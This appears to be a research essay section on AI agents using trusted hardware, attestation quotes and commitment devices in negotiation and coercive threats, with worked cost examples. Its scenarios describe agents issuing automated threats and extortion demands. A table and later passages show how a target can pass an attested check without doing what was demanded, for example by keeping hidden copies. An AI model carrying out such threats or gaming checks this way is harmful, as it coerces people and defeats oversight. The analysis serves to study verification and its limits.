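Research on cooperation between AI agents treats trusted hardware mainly as a way to make promises believable. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists it among technologies that could let people delegate commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on the state of the world.

An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. To solve this, *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, where the agents can examine the invention and negotiate. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention and the payment commitment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

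According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), disclosing an invention inside a trusted execution environment fully protects it only if its value is below a threshold, which depends on how secure the environment is. Above that threshold, the inventor does better to disclose only part of the idea. Attestation quotes offered in response to a threat have a similar limit, because the more a target would lose by complying, the more it gains by forging a quote.

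Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that can commit to forgetting information. In one example, a spy offers to sell a list of names to a buyer who wants to check it before paying. The sale can go ahead if the buyer can commit to forgetting the names unless it pays. In their formal game, the other players see whether an agent has used the technology to forget, which amounts to setting f to 0 and q to 1. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a computer could keep hidden copies and that researchers have broken trusted hardware. Their results therefore show what perfect proof of deletion would make possible, but a demander whose target runs its own server is far from having such proof.

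According to *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), agents can make a commitment reliable either by using cryptographic proofs that guarantee its integrity or by monitoring each other and penalising defection. A cryptographic proof can bring q close to 1 when the demand is to run a program, but when the demand is to delete something, the demander has to rely on monitoring and penalties.

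Demanders can also use commitment devices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make binding commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and remove any recourse when the stakes are high. An automated threat would be more credible than one a person has to carry out, but it might go ahead when an honest target's quote failed for a trivial reason.

### When honest quotes fail

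A genuine quote can fail verification because the chip maker's certificate service is down, a certificate has expired, or the demander's list of expected measurements is out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends partly on how fresh the reference values are and on the vendor's attestation infrastructure, and the target may control neither. For example, when Intel closed its EPID service, targets whose machines supported only EPID lost their usual way of having a quote checked.

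*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for AI agents that deal with other organisations, includes expired certificates in its threat model but leaves availability under heavy load out of scope. A demander with a fixed deadline has to plan for both.

In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of nuclear inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) assume that both sides lose something in resolving a false alarm and that inspections then continue. They conclude that planners may ignore false alarms, because the effect on the best inspection dates should be very small. That conclusion doesn't apply to a demander that carries out its threat after any rejection. In the example, false rejections add $250,000 to the expected cost of complying, a quarter of the cost of the act itself.

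Investigating rejected quotes would reduce this burden. Suppose an investigation costs an honest target $50,000, always clears it, and never clears a forger. The expected cost of false rejection then falls from $250,000 to $2,500, and the q needed to make the target comply falls from about 0.25 to 0.20. A real investigation would make some mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

The demander could also let the target try again. If failures are independent, one retry cuts f from 0.05 to 0.0025, but it also gives a forger a second chance. This lowers a q of 0.95 to about 0.90, which is still ample, but it lowers a q of 0.3 to 0.09, and a target that would have complied then does better by forging.

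Retries during an outage don't help, because every attempt fails for the same reason. The demander has to extend the deadline instead, which gives a dishonest target more time to prepare a forgery or copy the data. A target might disconnect its own server and blame the network. The demander can test some excuses itself, such as by checking whether the chip maker's service is down for everyone. It can also base the extension on the type of error, allowing a day to renew an expired certificate but no extra time for a wrong measurement.

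*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements between agents name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments. It cautions that people can resolve disputes only at human speed. It also suggests that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before any irreversible transaction. An agent making a threat could follow the same rule, so that a person reviews a rejected attestation quote before the agent does lasting harm.

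### Demands reshaped to suit the proof

A demander that can't verify what it wants may ask for something it can verify. The new demand is clearer, and an honest target can more easily prove that it has complied. But the target may then supply the proof without the result:

| What the demander wants | Attestable version | How the target can meet it without the result |
|---|---|---|
| The stolen file is gone | Run an approved deletion tool on the file | Keep another copy |
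| The hospital has the money | Run an approved payment program | Block the order after the program sends it |
| Network scanning stops | Run a server under a monitor that blocks scans | Scan from another server |

Better forgery detection doesn't solve this, because the quote is genuine. Suppose deleting the data costs the target $1 million, while running the tool and keeping a backup costs $10,000. With f at 0.05, the target's expected cost is $1.25 million if it deletes the data and $260,000 if it keeps the backup, so it will keep the backup even if q is 1.

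Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, argued that the Soviet Union could use some arms-control agreements to gain an advantage even if inspectors properly verified its compliance. A state seeking superiority could rationally accept inspection if some of its forces were becoming superfluous. Similarly, a target might readily prove that it had deleted a dataset it no longer needed.

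*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar idea to agreements between AI agents. The parties write the goal in formal terms, such as a set of hotel bookings recorded by hotel, night and amount. An agent must attach a proof to each command, and isolating software called the Airlock runs the command only if the proof is valid. When the agent proves that the goal holds, the contract releases the escrowed money without anyone's approval. The parties have to trust the tools' descriptions of the world, but not the agent or each other. If a booking tool records a room that the hotel has already given to someone else, the agent can prove that it met the goal even though the traveller has no room.

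Reshaping a demand works better when the new version meets the demander's need in another way. A company whose customers' card numbers were stolen could demand enough money to replace the cards, instead of demanding that the thief delete the file. It can see the payment in its own account, and once the banks cancel the old cards, any remaining copies of the numbers are useless. But the file would still contain the customers' names and addresses, which the company can't replace.
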